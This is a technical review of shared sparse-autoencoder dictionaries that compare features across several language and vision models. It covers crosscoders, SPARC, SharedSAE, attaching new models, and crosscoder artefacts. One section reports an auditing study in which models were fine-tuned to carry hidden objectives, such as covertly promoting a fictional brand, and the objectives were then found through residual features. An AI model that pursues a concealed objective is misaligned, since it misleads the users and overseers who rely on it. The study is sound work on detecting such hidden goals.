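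A more relevant experiment covered ten layers in each of three models of increasing size. The early layers of all three tended to share features, and so did the late layers. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that new kinds of feature appear in the middle layers as models grow.

A crosscoder's code is a sum over all its models, so someone studying only Llama would still have to run the others at inference. The crosscoder also has only one strength per feature for each input, so it can't record that a feature is strong in one model and absent from another on the same text. Jiralerspong and Bricken later applied crosscoders to unrelated models, reserving part of the dictionary for each, but they were looking for differences between the models.

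### Universal SAEs let one model supply the code

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the need to run every model. At each training step, they pick one model $i$ at random, encode only its activations, and reconstruct all the models from the result:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_j\Big\lVert A^{(j)}-\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}_{\mathrm{enc}}(A^{(i)}-b^{(i)})\big)\,D^{(j)}\Big\rVert_F .$$

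$A^{(j)}$ holds model $j$'s activations for a batch of inputs, and $D^{(j)}$ holds its decoder directions. During training, each encoder has to work without the others, so at inference a researcher needs only the model under study.

A Universal SAE with 6,144 features was trained on the final layers of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned to match images with captions) and ViT (which learned to classify images). More than 1,000 features fired about equally often in all three models, but that doesn't mean they fired together. When a feature fired in one model, it fired in all three on the same patch of the image only 27 to 34 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

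Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model and looked for the Universal SAE's features in it. With one-to-one matching and a cosine threshold of 0.5, they found 38 per cent of the features for ViT, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 23 per cent for SigLIP. They explain that joint training "naturally selects for" features that all the models represent well, because these reduce the total error most. That is plausible, but their baseline was random directions, not a second separately trained SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same language model can differ in more than half their features, so the random seed could account for much of the mismatch.

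### SPARC makes the models select features together

Nothing in a Universal SAE forces two encoders to pick the same features for the same input. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, impose this directly. They add up the models' encoder scores $h^s$ and select the $k$ features with the highest totals:

$$I=\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_s h^s\Big),\qquad z^s_i=\begin{cases}\mathrm{ReLU}(h^s_i)&\text{if } i\in I,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

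All the models use the features in $I$, but each keeps its own strengths $z^s$. The loss is

$$\sum_s E\big(x^s,D_s(z^s)\big)+\lambda\sum_{s\neq t}E\big(x^t,D_t(z^s)\big),$$

where $x^s$ is model $s$'s activation, $D_s$ its decoder, and $E$ the squared error relative to the size of the activation. The second sum is called cross-reconstruction. It requires model $t$'s decoder to rebuild $t$'s activation from model $s$'s strengths, which encourages each feature to carry the same information in both.

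The SPARC paper trains a dictionary of 8,192 features on DINOv2 and on CLIP's image and text encoders. To test whether a feature has the same meaning in two encoders, the paper takes the 50 samples on which the feature is strongest in each encoder and compares how often each object label appears. A score of 1 means the labels are identical.

| Feature selection | Cross-reconstruction | Similarity of labels |
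|---|---|---|
| Joint (full SPARC) | Yes | 0.80 |
| Joint | No | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | Built into its loss | 0.22 |

Most of the gain comes from joint selection, but it also makes the test easier to pass. If a feature is active on the same 60 images in two encoders, any two sets of 50 drawn from those images share at least 40, however differently the encoders rank them.

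SPARC needs every model at inference to make the selection. It also takes more compute to train, because each batch requires $M^2$ decoder passes for $M$ models, compared with $M$ for a Universal SAE. The training time was still manageable, at about two hours for ten encoders on one GPU.

The larger panel made reconstruction worse for some models. DINOv2's explained variance fell from 0.69 in the panel of three to 0.38 in the panel of ten, while that of CLIP's text encoder rose from 0.73 to 0.79. Atlas makers would need to check each model's reconstruction whenever they changed the panel.

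### How SharedSAE works, step by step

Ognev and colleagues published SharedSAE in September 2026. It keeps joint selection and cross-reconstruction but can run on a single model. The token-window algorithm produces its training examples, so each example contains every model's activation at the end of the same stretch of text.

1. Each model's encoder gives every feature a score, with negative scores set to zero. Call this list $a_m$ for model $m$.
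2. SharedSAE divides each list by its length, so that models with large activations don't count for more. The result is the model's vote.
3. It adds up the votes and selects the $k$ features with the highest totals. This is the index set $I$.
4. Each model keeps its original scores for the features in $I$ and sets the rest to zero. The normalisation affects only the selection, so the strengths keep their natural size.
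5. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from these strengths. It also reconstructs that activation from every other model's strengths, after rescaling them to suit the target model.
6. Half the time, training skips the vote and uses one randomly chosen model's top $k$ features for all the models.

The selection rule is therefore

$$I=\begin{cases}\mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{N}a_m/\lVert a_m\rVert\Big)&\text{half the time,}\\[4pt]\mathrm{TopK}(a_u)\ \text{for a random model } u&\text{the other half,}\end{cases}$$

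and the loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_m E(x_m,\hat x_m)+\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'}E(x_{m'},\hat x_{m\to m'}),$$

plus a small term that revives features which have stopped firing. Here $\hat x_{m\to m'}$ is the reconstruction of model $m'$ from model $m$'s strengths.

As a toy example, suppose two models share four features, $k=2$, and model A's scores are about a hundred times larger than model B's.

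| Feature | A's score | B's score | Sum of scores | A's vote | B's vote | Sum of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, city name | 80 | 0.6 | 80.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 2, French text | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3, date | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4, chess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without normalisation, the sum selects features 1 and 3, which are A's top two, and B loses its strongest feature. If the decoder directions are perpendicular, A keeps all of its squared length and B keeps only 36 per cent. With normalisation, the sum selects features 1 and 2. B then keeps all of its squared length, while A loses the date feature and keeps 64 per cent. A shared selection still loses something whenever the models' top features differ, but the loss no longer always falls on the model with the smaller activations.

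After the normalised vote, A's strengths are (80, 0, 0, 0) and B's are (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). To reconstruct B from A, SharedSAE multiplies A's strengths by 1/100, the ratio of the lengths of the two score lists. B's decoder then rebuilds B's activation from the only nonzero strength, 0.8 for the city name.

### Removing one component at a time

Ognev and colleagues tested most of these choices in a smaller setup, with 800,000 text positions and ten passes through the data. In the table, "relative explained variance" is the shared dictionary's explained variance divided by that of the separate SAEs.

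| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add raw scores instead of votes | Relative explained variance falls from 93.0% to 91.9% |
| Never select with one model in training | Gemma's score when selecting alone falls from 0.73 to 0.16 |
| Drop cross-reconstruction | Explained variance from one model to another falls from 0.60 to 0.04 |
| Rescale by a learned constant for each model | Explained variance from one model to another falls from 0.60 to 0.55 |
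| Don't rescale at all | Reconstruction becomes far worse than predicting the mean |

The second row matters most in practice, because a dictionary can look good when all the models select features together but fail when a researcher has only one of them. The fourth row qualifies the figures for reconstruction between models. The standard rescaling uses the length of the target model's own scores, so a researcher who has only the source model has to use the learned constant.

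Dropping cross-reconstruction lowered the models' self-reconstruction only slightly, from 94.5 to 94.3 per cent. Good reconstruction of every model therefore doesn't show that a feature carries the same information in all of them.

### Reconstruction on four language models

For the main comparison, Ognev and colleagues used Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Every method had 32,768 features, with 128 active per token, and trained on the same 3.9 million positions. Training stopped when the results levelled off or after 64 passes through the data. The last column shows how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the average activation.

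| Dictionary | Models needed to select features | Mean explained variance | Mean without Gemma | Prediction retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | One | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | One | 0.803 | 0.798 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | One | 0.760 | 0.751 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, run on one model | One (designed for all) | 0.613 | 0.734 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | All | 0.574 | 0.687 | 0.882 |

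SharedSAE retains 96.6 per cent of the separate SAEs' explained variance. It has as many trainable parameters as four separate SAEs, because each model still needs its own encoder and decoder. It reduces the labelling work, because there is one list of 32,768 features to describe instead of four.

The low means for SPARC and the crosscoder come largely from Gemma, where explained variance was only 0.25 for SPARC and 0.23 for the crosscoder. Without Gemma, the ranking is the same but the gaps are much smaller. SPARC also does better when used as intended, reaching 0.732 when all four models select together. But its scores here rely on the true length of each activation, which SPARC discards. With a fixed scale for each model instead, its mean when run on one model falls to 0.490.

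SharedSAE does slightly better with one model selecting alone (0.803) than with all four voting (0.799), because each model can then use the features that suit it. It distorts predictions more than the last column shows. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the model's next-token probabilities moved about 20 per cent further from the originals than with separate SAEs.

### How far the models agree on each feature

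Reconstruction scores don't show whether feature 412 behaves the same way in Qwen and Gemma, so Ognev and colleagues compared which features the models select on held-out text and how strongly those features fire.

| Measure | SharedSAE | Universal SAE | SPARC | Separate SAEs, matched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median correlation of strengths, selecting together | 0.90 | – | 0.94 | – |
| Median correlation of strengths, selecting alone | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
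| Features all four models select on the same token, out of 128 | 59 | 50 | 49 | – |
| Overlap between two models' 50 strongest tokens for a feature | 31.5 | 28 | 0 | 13.5 |

When features are selected separately for each model, SharedSAE's features correlate about as well between different models as the best matches between two SAEs trained on Qwen3 alone with different seeds, which had a median correlation of 0.77. The correlation was above 0.5 for 86 per cent of SharedSAE's features, compared with 35 per cent of features matched after training.

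The zeros for SPARC understate how well its four models agree. On any given token, they still share 49 of 128 features. On its own, Gemma ever selects only 7,719 features, while OLMo selects 31,097. In pairs without Gemma, the median comes mainly from features that hardly ever fire. In pairs with Gemma, which cover the frequently used features, SPARC's correlations are between 0.74 and 0.77. The comparison also favours SharedSAE, which trained for about 60 passes through the data, while the versions of SPARC and Universal SAE in these rows trained for only 8 and 32.

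To measure how many models use each feature, they count the tokens $n_m$ on which model $m$ selects it alone and compute

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_m n_m\big)^2}{\sum_m n_m^2}.$$

Counts of 100, 100, 100 and 100 give 4; counts of 100, 100, 0 and 0 give 2; and counts of 100, 0, 0 and 0 give 1. Most SharedSAE features score close to 4, but the formula ignores whether the models select the feature on the same tokens, so these scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Two versions of the measure gave 3.88 and 3.90, but randomly pairing features that fire about equally often still gave 3.65 and 3.43.

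Across 100,000 tokens, 13,570 features were used regularly (on at least 0.1 per cent of tokens) by at least one model. All four models regularly used 10,776 of these (79 per cent), two or three used 1,650, and only one used the remaining 1,144. Blocking the features that only one model used changed that model's explained variance by only about 0.001.

Even among these 1,144 features, most are not exclusive to one model. The researchers checked the encoder scores, before any selection, for the 66 features whose strengths showed little or no correlation between models. For 41 of them, the other models responded to the same tokens. Only 24 features, or 0.07 per cent of the dictionary, responded in a single model, and 21 of those responded only in Gemma.

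The features that all four models select account for most of the explained variance. Keeping only these features, about 59 of the 128 on each token, gave a mean explained variance of 0.725, compared with 0.803 for all 128. Keeping the same number of each model's strongest features gave 0.746, so the shared features are nearly as useful as the strongest ones.

### Does joint training create the agreement?

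These figures might reflect what the models have in common or how the dictionary was trained, since joint training favours features that several models can use. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain the mechanism for crosscoders. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that uses it, with a sparsity penalty of 1 per model. A feature shared by two models gives a net gain of 6 − 2 = 4, while a feature exclusive to one model gives 3 − 1 = 2. If the dictionary has room for only one more feature, training favours the shared one. An exclusive feature would have to reduce the error by 5 to match it, which it can do by firing more often or by representing several things at once.

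In tests on artificial data, features exclusive to one model fired more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450. In crosscoders trained on real models, exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of them responded to unrelated things. So a crosscoder tends to undercount the differences between models and to mix together those it finds.

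SharedSAE doesn't have the same sparsity penalty, but it selects only 128 features at a time, jointly for all four models. A feature that only Gemma needs therefore takes up one of the 128 places for every model, so the dictionary would probably contain few features exclusive to one model even if the models had many. Cross-reconstruction also favours shared features. In the smaller set-up, removing it lowered the median correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70.

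Ognev and colleagues reply by letting each model select its features independently. Agreement that came only from the shared selection should then disappear, as it does for most of SPARC's features. In SharedSAE, the median correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.79, still far above the 0.43 for separate SAEs.

This reply rules out the shared selection at test time as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out training, because the encoders were still trained together. In half of that training, one model's selection was also used for the other three. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three criteria (which features the models select and how strongly those features fire). They consider two other tests stronger evidence: whether labels transfer between models, and whether a new model can join the frozen dictionary.

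Some of their other checks depend less on the selection:

- They encoded one model's activations with that model selecting alone, used another model's decoder with a fixed scale, and put the result into the second model. It retained 94 per cent of that model's predictive ability, compared with 95 to 97 per cent for the model's own code.
- They compared how the decoder directions are arranged in different models. The SVCCA score was 0.34, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the RSA score was 0.31, against 0. This agreement is real but modest.
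- They built three artificial models from 512 known features. Requiring one shared list recovered those features as well as matching separate SAEs did, and recovery collapsed in a control without sharing.

The artificial test shows that using a shared dictionary loses nothing when the models share their features. A harder test would mix shared and exclusive features in known proportions and measure how many of the exclusive ones the dictionary retains.

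Joint training is also limited in how much agreement it can create. Each encoder is a linear map followed by a selection, so it can only pick out information that its model's activations already contain in a fairly simple form. Joint training can, however, choose between equally good descriptions. In the earlier example of a plane that two SAEs split into different sets of three directions, a joint dictionary would use one split for both models, removing the mismatch without changing either model.

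SharedSAE is therefore good evidence that one list of features can describe four different models almost as well as four separate lists can, which is what a reference dictionary needs to do. It is much weaker evidence that researchers would find the same list if they studied each model separately, or that each model has few features of its own.

### Private features and a shared space

One response to the objection is to give each model a private part of the dictionary for whatever it doesn't share with the others. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) does this for vision models, using one encoder for all the models, one shared decoder, and a private decoder for each model. A learned gate between 0 and 1 divides each feature's strength between the shared decoder and the private one.

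On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared and private decoders together explained 60 per cent of the variance, and the shared decoder alone explained 54 per cent. The loss separately penalises any error left by the shared decoder alone, so training pushes as much as possible into the shared part. The figures therefore don't show that the models share nine-tenths of what the dictionary captures.

Zhu and Luo criticise Universal SAEs and SPARC for aligning only the numbering of features, while each model keeps its own directions. Zhu and Luo's own shared decoder uses one direction per feature for all the models. But they project each model's activations to a common dimension with a different fixed random matrix, so the same image gets unrelated vectors in different models. If two models had identical codes for an image, the shared decoder would give them identical reconstructions, which could not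 fit both vectors well. This design therefore trades off agreement between the codes against accurate reconstruction.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* reverses the order, aligning the models before training the dictionary. It first trains a dense shared space with 3,072 dimensions, using a linear encoder and decoder for each model and two small networks that all the models share. The loss penalizes errors in reconstructing each model's activations, both from its own activations and from the other models', and it pulls the models' representations of the same text to nearly the same position. The method then trains an ordinary TopK SAE in that space, with the same encoder, decoder and feature numbering for every model.

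This makes the SAE simpler, but the agreement now comes from training the dense space. Before training, the researchers also screened the models for compatibility by fitting a linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B. They kept only models whose map picked the right text out of 4,096 more than half the time. The candidates scored either at least 90 per cent or at most 5 per cent, so some models clearly don't align well. The finding that two models share about 24 of 32 active features therefore applies to models already known to align well.

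### Small models, one depth and English text

The four base models in SharedSAE have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models. Larger models may have more features that the others lack, and nobody has tested a shared dictionary of this kind on them. The training text was all in English, so other languages remain untested.

Most of the results come from layers about 85 per cent of the way through the models. In the smaller set-up, Ognev and colleagues also trained SharedSAE on layers halfway through. With one model selecting alone, it explained 92 to 96 per cent as much variance there as each separate SAE. This is encouraging because rotations had worked poorly in the middle layers of the five models that Gabriel and colleagues compared.

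Compute is not yet a serious obstacle, since training the four-model dictionary took about four hours on one GPU. But the number of cross-reconstructions rises from 12 with four models to 90 with ten. Training on larger panels would probably require sampling pairs of models instead of using every pair at each step.

A joint dictionary also depends on the random seed used to train it. Three training runs of SharedSAE had explained variances within 0.003 of one another, but they may still have learned different features, because SAEs with different features can reconstruct equally well. An atlas built this way would therefore still need several joint dictionaries, trained from different seeds, to show which entries recur. Separate entries also may not stand for separate concepts, since two entries in the SharedSAE dictionary both respond to the word "United".

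## Attaching a new model and finding what the reference lacks

Developers release new models far more often than anyone will retrain a shared dictionary. A useful reference therefore has to accept models it wasn't trained on, without changing its existing features or their labels. It also has to record what is specific to each new model, as the individual maps in the MIDB collection do for people. Otherwise, every attached model will look like a slightly blurred copy of the panel.

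### Three ways to attach a model

Ognev and colleagues trained a SharedSAE dictionary on Qwen3, Llama and OLMo, then attached Gemma 3 1B to it in three ways.

The simplest way to attach a new model is to fit a linear map from its activations to those of one of the panel models. For Gemma, a fitted map converted its activations to Qwen3's, Qwen3's encoder and decoder ran on the result, and a second map returned the output to Gemma's coordinates. Atlas-Alignment also reuses an existing dictionary through a fitted map.

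Another way to attach Gemma is to fit only a new decoder. The panel models process the text and supply the feature strengths, and the decoder turns these into an estimate of Gemma's activation. Gemma's own activations don't affect which features are active.

The recommended method trains a new encoder and decoder for Gemma and leaves those of the panel models frozen. The design doesn't tie feature 412 in Gemma to feature 412 in Llama, so training has to match them. Half the time, the panel models jointly select which 128 features to use, and Gemma's encoder supplies their strengths. The other half, Gemma's encoder also selects the features, as it will have to when a researcher studies Gemma alone.

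| What researchers fit | Models they must run afterwards | Gemma: share of a dedicated SAE's explained variance | Gemma: median correlation with panel models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear maps to and from Qwen3 | Gemma | 0.692 | 0.72 |
| Decoder only | The panel models | 0.795 | – |
| Encoder and decoder | Gemma | 0.984 | 0.79 |

The linear map reconstructs Gemma worst, but it matches features nearly as well as the full method. For a typical feature, Gemma and a panel model share 29.5 of the 50 tokens on which it is strongest, compared with 32 for the full method. Much of the reconstruction loss probably occurs when the second map recreates Gemma's activation from a reconstruction of Qwen3's. A linear map may be good enough for someone who only wants to look up labels.

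When they left out each of the four models in turn, the full method reached 97 to 98 per cent of a dedicated SAE's explained variance. Each attachment took less than 50 minutes on one GPU. But the dedicated SAEs in this comparison had evidently trained for only eight passes through the data, like the attached models, and were still improving. The attached models reached 94 to 96 per cent of the explained variance of the fully trained SAEs from the main experiment.

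### A hybrid architecture and an instruction-tuned model

Qwen3.5 2B has a different design from the panel models. Three in four of its blocks use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the earlier text instead of attending to each earlier token. When attached to the four-model dictionary, the model reached 0.972 of a dedicated SAE's explained variance, compared with 0.881 for a new decoder alone and 0.670 for a linear map.

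The result depended on having the new model's encoder select some of the features during training. When Ognev and colleagues trained the model only on the panel's selections, it worked well as long as the panel kept selecting. Run alone, it explained 35 per cent of the variance, compared with 78 per cent when its encoder had made half the selections in training. Anyone testing an attachment should therefore run the new model alone.

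Qwen3.5 comes from the same developer as one of the panel models, so it is a better test of a new architecture than of a new lineage. Hunyuan 1.8B, a transformer from Tencent, is unrelated to any panel model and reached 1.010 of its dedicated SAE. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B reached 1.006.

The researchers checked whether six labelled features kept their meaning in these three models, and found correlations of 0.64 to 0.99 with the panel models. A feature for "would" in hypothetical clauses correlated at 0.95 or more, while one for hedged statements correlated at 0.74 to 0.86.

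The instruction-tuned result is less reassuring than it looks because the text consisted of educational web pages, with no conversations. Features that instruction tuning added for refusing requests or following a chat format would rarely have fired on this text, so leaving them out would barely have reduced the explained variance.

### The Reference Feature Atlas

Wu and Che attach a model by fitting only a decoder, then train a second dictionary on whatever the decoder fails to reproduce. They use five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. To test the method on models that an atlas was not built from, they build two atlases of 65,536 features, each from four of the five models. Atlas A leaves out Mistral, and Atlas B leaves out Qwen.

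One encoder takes the activations of all four panel models and produces a single code $z_A(x)$ for each position $x$ in the text. To attach a target model with activation $h_\star(x)$, they freeze the code and fit a decoder matrix $D_\star$:

$$\hat h_\star(x)=D_\star z_A(x),\qquad r_\star(x)=h_\star(x)-D_\star z_A(x).$$

Each column of $D_\star$ gives the target's direction for one labelled feature. The residual $r_\star$ is the part of the activation that the atlas misses, and an SAE trained on it provides the residual features. An auditor can then study the target through the shared features, the residual features or both.

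Mistral and Qwen are each in one panel but not the other, so their results show the effect of leaving a model out of a panel. The loss column gives the rise in next-token prediction loss, in nats, when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Model | Unexplained variance, in panel | Unexplained variance, held out | Added loss, in panel | Added loss, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
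| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Unexplained variance was between 0.31 and 0.41 for the other three models, which were always in the panel. The added loss for held-out Qwen is large enough to cut the probability of the correct next token to roughly a third of its usual value.

Leaving a model out of the panel raised unexplained variance by 24 percentage points for Mistral and 20 for Qwen, so Qwen does not stand out on this measure. It differs because the missing part matters much more to its predictions. Wu and Che instead read the Qwen result as a measure of how much of Qwen lies outside the panel.

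The shared features still carry some useful information about held-out models. The researchers found atlas features linked to refusal, translated them through each target model's decoder and added them to its activations. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28 to 58 per cent in Mistral and from 74 to 98 per cent in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests.

### The residual measures what the panel fails to predict

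The code $z_A(x)$ does not depend on the target, so it is identical for any two attached models given the same text. The decoder therefore shows how well the panel's features predict the target's activations, not which features are active in the target.

Suppose a panel feature for "bank" has strength 2 in both "river bank" and "investment bank". Along one direction, the target's activation is 2 for the river and 0 for the investment bank. The least-squares decoder weight is

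$$\frac{2\times2+2\times0}{2^2+2^2}=0.5.$$

| Phrase | Panel's code | Target's activation | Atlas's prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River bank | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Investment bank | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The atlas shows the feature as equally strong in both phrases and assigns the target an average response that it never produces. The individual variation remains only in the residual, where it may look like two new features. The target merely responds to a narrower set of cases and has no concept that the panel lacks.

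This effect was large in the Gemma test. Training only a new decoder left a gap of 20.5 percentage points to the dedicated SAE, and training an encoder as well closed 92 per cent of that gap with the same list of features. Most of what a residual dictionary would have received was therefore already in the reference. The proportion could differ for Wu and Che's larger models, on which nobody has tried the same comparison.

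Leaving a model out of the panel means that the dictionary no longer trains on that model and that the model's activations no longer help compute the code. Some of the rise in unexplained variance for Mistral and Qwen must come from the second change.

### Finding planted objectives

To test the residual dictionary on a known difference, Wu and Che gave Mistral and Qwen hidden objectives by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. One version promoted a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, another defended Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and a third inserted praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Each showed its objective on suitable prompts and behaved normally on control prompts.

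They fitted the decoder on neutral text, then trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the residuals from both sets of conversations. They ranked the features by how much more strongly they fired when the model was pursuing its objective. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three on each model. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder that compared the altered model with Llama.

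Subtracting the panel's predictions should help here, since it removes much of the ordinary language that would otherwise fill the dictionary. But the comparison doesn't isolate that benefit, because the residual SAE trained on the same conversations that revealed the objective. For the dessert brand, those conversations supplied 9,991 of its 17,056 token positions. The other two methods trained on 400 million tokens each, so the objective was probably a tiny part of their data. An ordinary SAE trained on the same conversations, or a crosscoder between Mistral before and after the change, would be a fairer comparison.

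Suppressing the directions of the top six residual features during generation reduced the planted objective from 100 per cent of answers to none, which shows that these features were connected to the behaviour. The drop was abrupt, from 59 per cent of answers at a strength of −14 to 5 per cent at −15. Wu and Che warn that answers produced under suppression can become generic, so they treat the intervention as a diagnostic and not a repair.

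The test used prompts that already brought out the objective and controls that did not, and an auditor would rarely have both. It therefore shows that the method can locate the features behind a known behaviour, but not that it would reveal a behaviour that nobody suspected.

### Political framing in Qwen

The Qwen case used a real model with no planted objective. Wu and Che took 96 political texts that the model had generated and compared them with 96 neutral ones about institutions. The shared features responded to similar subjects in Qwen and Mistral, including protests, surveillance and media regulation. Qwen's residual features responded to particular ways of continuing a text on those subjects, such as justifying emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights.

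Suppressing these features reduced the share of Qwen's answers that declined to engage from 100 to 64 per cent on one set of prompts, and the share framed around law and order from 100 to 42 per cent on another. Each set had 20 prompts, with 50 answers to each prompt, and automated rules scored the answers. Answers to 100 questions about mathematics, code, recipes and weather hardly changed.

This is reasonable evidence that the features affect how Qwen writes about politics, but weaker evidence that only Qwen has them. Mistral's residual also had political features, including ones about denying protest permits and treating surveillance as a defence against terrorism. The controls were far from politics, so they show that the model still worked, but not that the intervention changed only the intended framing. Repeating the intervention with a random direction of the same size would help to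 test that.

### Sparsity penalties can make shared features look exclusive

Crosscoders are another way to look for differences between models. If a feature's decoder direction has zero length in one model, the feature appears to be exclusive to the other. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the training penalty can produce this pattern even when both models have the feature.

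In what they call complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a short direction to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1 whenever it fires, and its direction should have length 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. If the penalty is 1 per unit of length, training chooses the length $b$ that minimises

$$(c-b)^2+b,$$

where $c$ is the correct length. The solution is $b=c-0.5$, or zero if that would be negative. The chat model's direction shrinks to 0.5 and the base model's to 0. The feature now looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has it at half the strength.

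In the other artefact, latent decoupling, a concept shared by both models is split into two features, one for each model. As in the earlier example, the penalty can be the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones, so it doesn't push training to merge them. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one in each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

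They check for both problems with latent scaling. For feature $j$, with strength $f_j$ and chat-model direction $d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$, they find the multiple that best fits each model's activations:

$$\beta_j^m=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}-h^m(x_i)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \nu_j=\frac{\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}}}{\beta_j^{\mathrm{chat}}}.$$

A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the toy example, the best multiples are 1 for the base model and 2 for the chat model, and their ratio of 0.5 recovers the true difference in strength. Applying the same calculation separately to the base model's reconstruction and to its reconstruction error shows which artefact is responsible. A shrunken feature appears in the error, while a decoupled feature appears in the reconstruction.

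In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the check. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, an informal account of the work, reports that many of these features had already seemed more like noise than meaningful concepts.

A BatchTopK crosscoder largely avoids both artefacts, because it has no penalty on length and because splitting a concept into two features uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of its apparently exclusive features passed the check. They also mattered more to behaviour. Adding the features that looked most specific to the chat model to the base model's activations closed 50 per cent of the gap in predictions near the start of a response, compared with 6 per cent for an equal number of lower-ranked features.

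Neither crosscoder captured the whole difference. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the change in behaviour as the part it reconstructed. Even an accurate list of exclusive features can therefore miss much of what distinguishes two models.

### Reserving features for each model

BatchTopK removes the penalty on length, but training still favours features that help to reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder deals with this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. Of its 131,072 features, 6,554 can reconstruct only the first model, 6,554 can reconstruct only the second, and the other 117,964 are shared. Training doesn't push a reserved feature to become shared, because that feature can't be used to reconstruct the other model.

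They tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold all the concepts. But in most settings, it also put more shared concepts in the reserved sections. The researchers accept this tradeoff because a safety auditor can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a feature that never appears.

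Besides the features for Chinese Communist Party alignment and copyright refusals, they found one for American exceptionalism in Llama and one in GPT-OSS that makes the model identify itself as ChatGPT. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model usually invented the requested text instead of reproducing it.

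Most of the reserved features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers set the number of reserved features before training, so it does not measure how different the models are. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for initial screening, then testing anything interesting further.

One of those tests scores how exclusive a feature is. It uses a separate linear map to transfer the feature's direction from one model to the other, and both models are then steered with the feature. A language model rates how similar the effects are, and a feature whose effects are completely different gets the highest exclusivity score, 5. The reserved features scored higher than the apparently exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder.

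A failed transfer can also produce a score of 5. One Llama feature with that score makes Llama talk about floating islands, but after the transfer it made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen can presumably represent floating islands, so the map more likely produced the wrong direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that a representation is exclusive, not that the other model lacks the concept.

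### Why a feature may seem to be missing

A feature may seem to be missing from the reference because the models really differ, or because of the method, the texts or the panel.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The attachment fits poorly | Train an encoder for the new model and see whether existing features cover the gap |
| The texts don't trigger the feature | Add texts written to trigger it, then fit the attachment again |
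| The panel is too narrow | Rebuild the reference with other models, including relatives of the new one |
| The new model really differs | Find the feature again with other SAE seeds, and test whether other models respond to the same texts |

A poor fit is the easiest cause of a residual to rule out. In the planted-objective test, Wu and Che fitted one of Mistral's decoders on 52,622 token positions, fewer than the atlas's 65,536 features. They used ridge regression, which pulls poorly supported weights towards zero, so a feature that rarely fired in those texts would look unused by Mistral even if Mistral had it, and its contribution would end up in the residual. Repeating the fit with more text would show which features are affected. As a control, researchers can leave a familiar model out of the panel and attach it in the same way. If it leaves a similar residual, the new model's residual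 is not unusual.

More text of the same kind won't help if the text never contains what the feature responds to. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40 per cent of the features exclusive to the chat model fired mainly on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. The window-matching algorithm skips those tokens, so researchers would have to match them separately.

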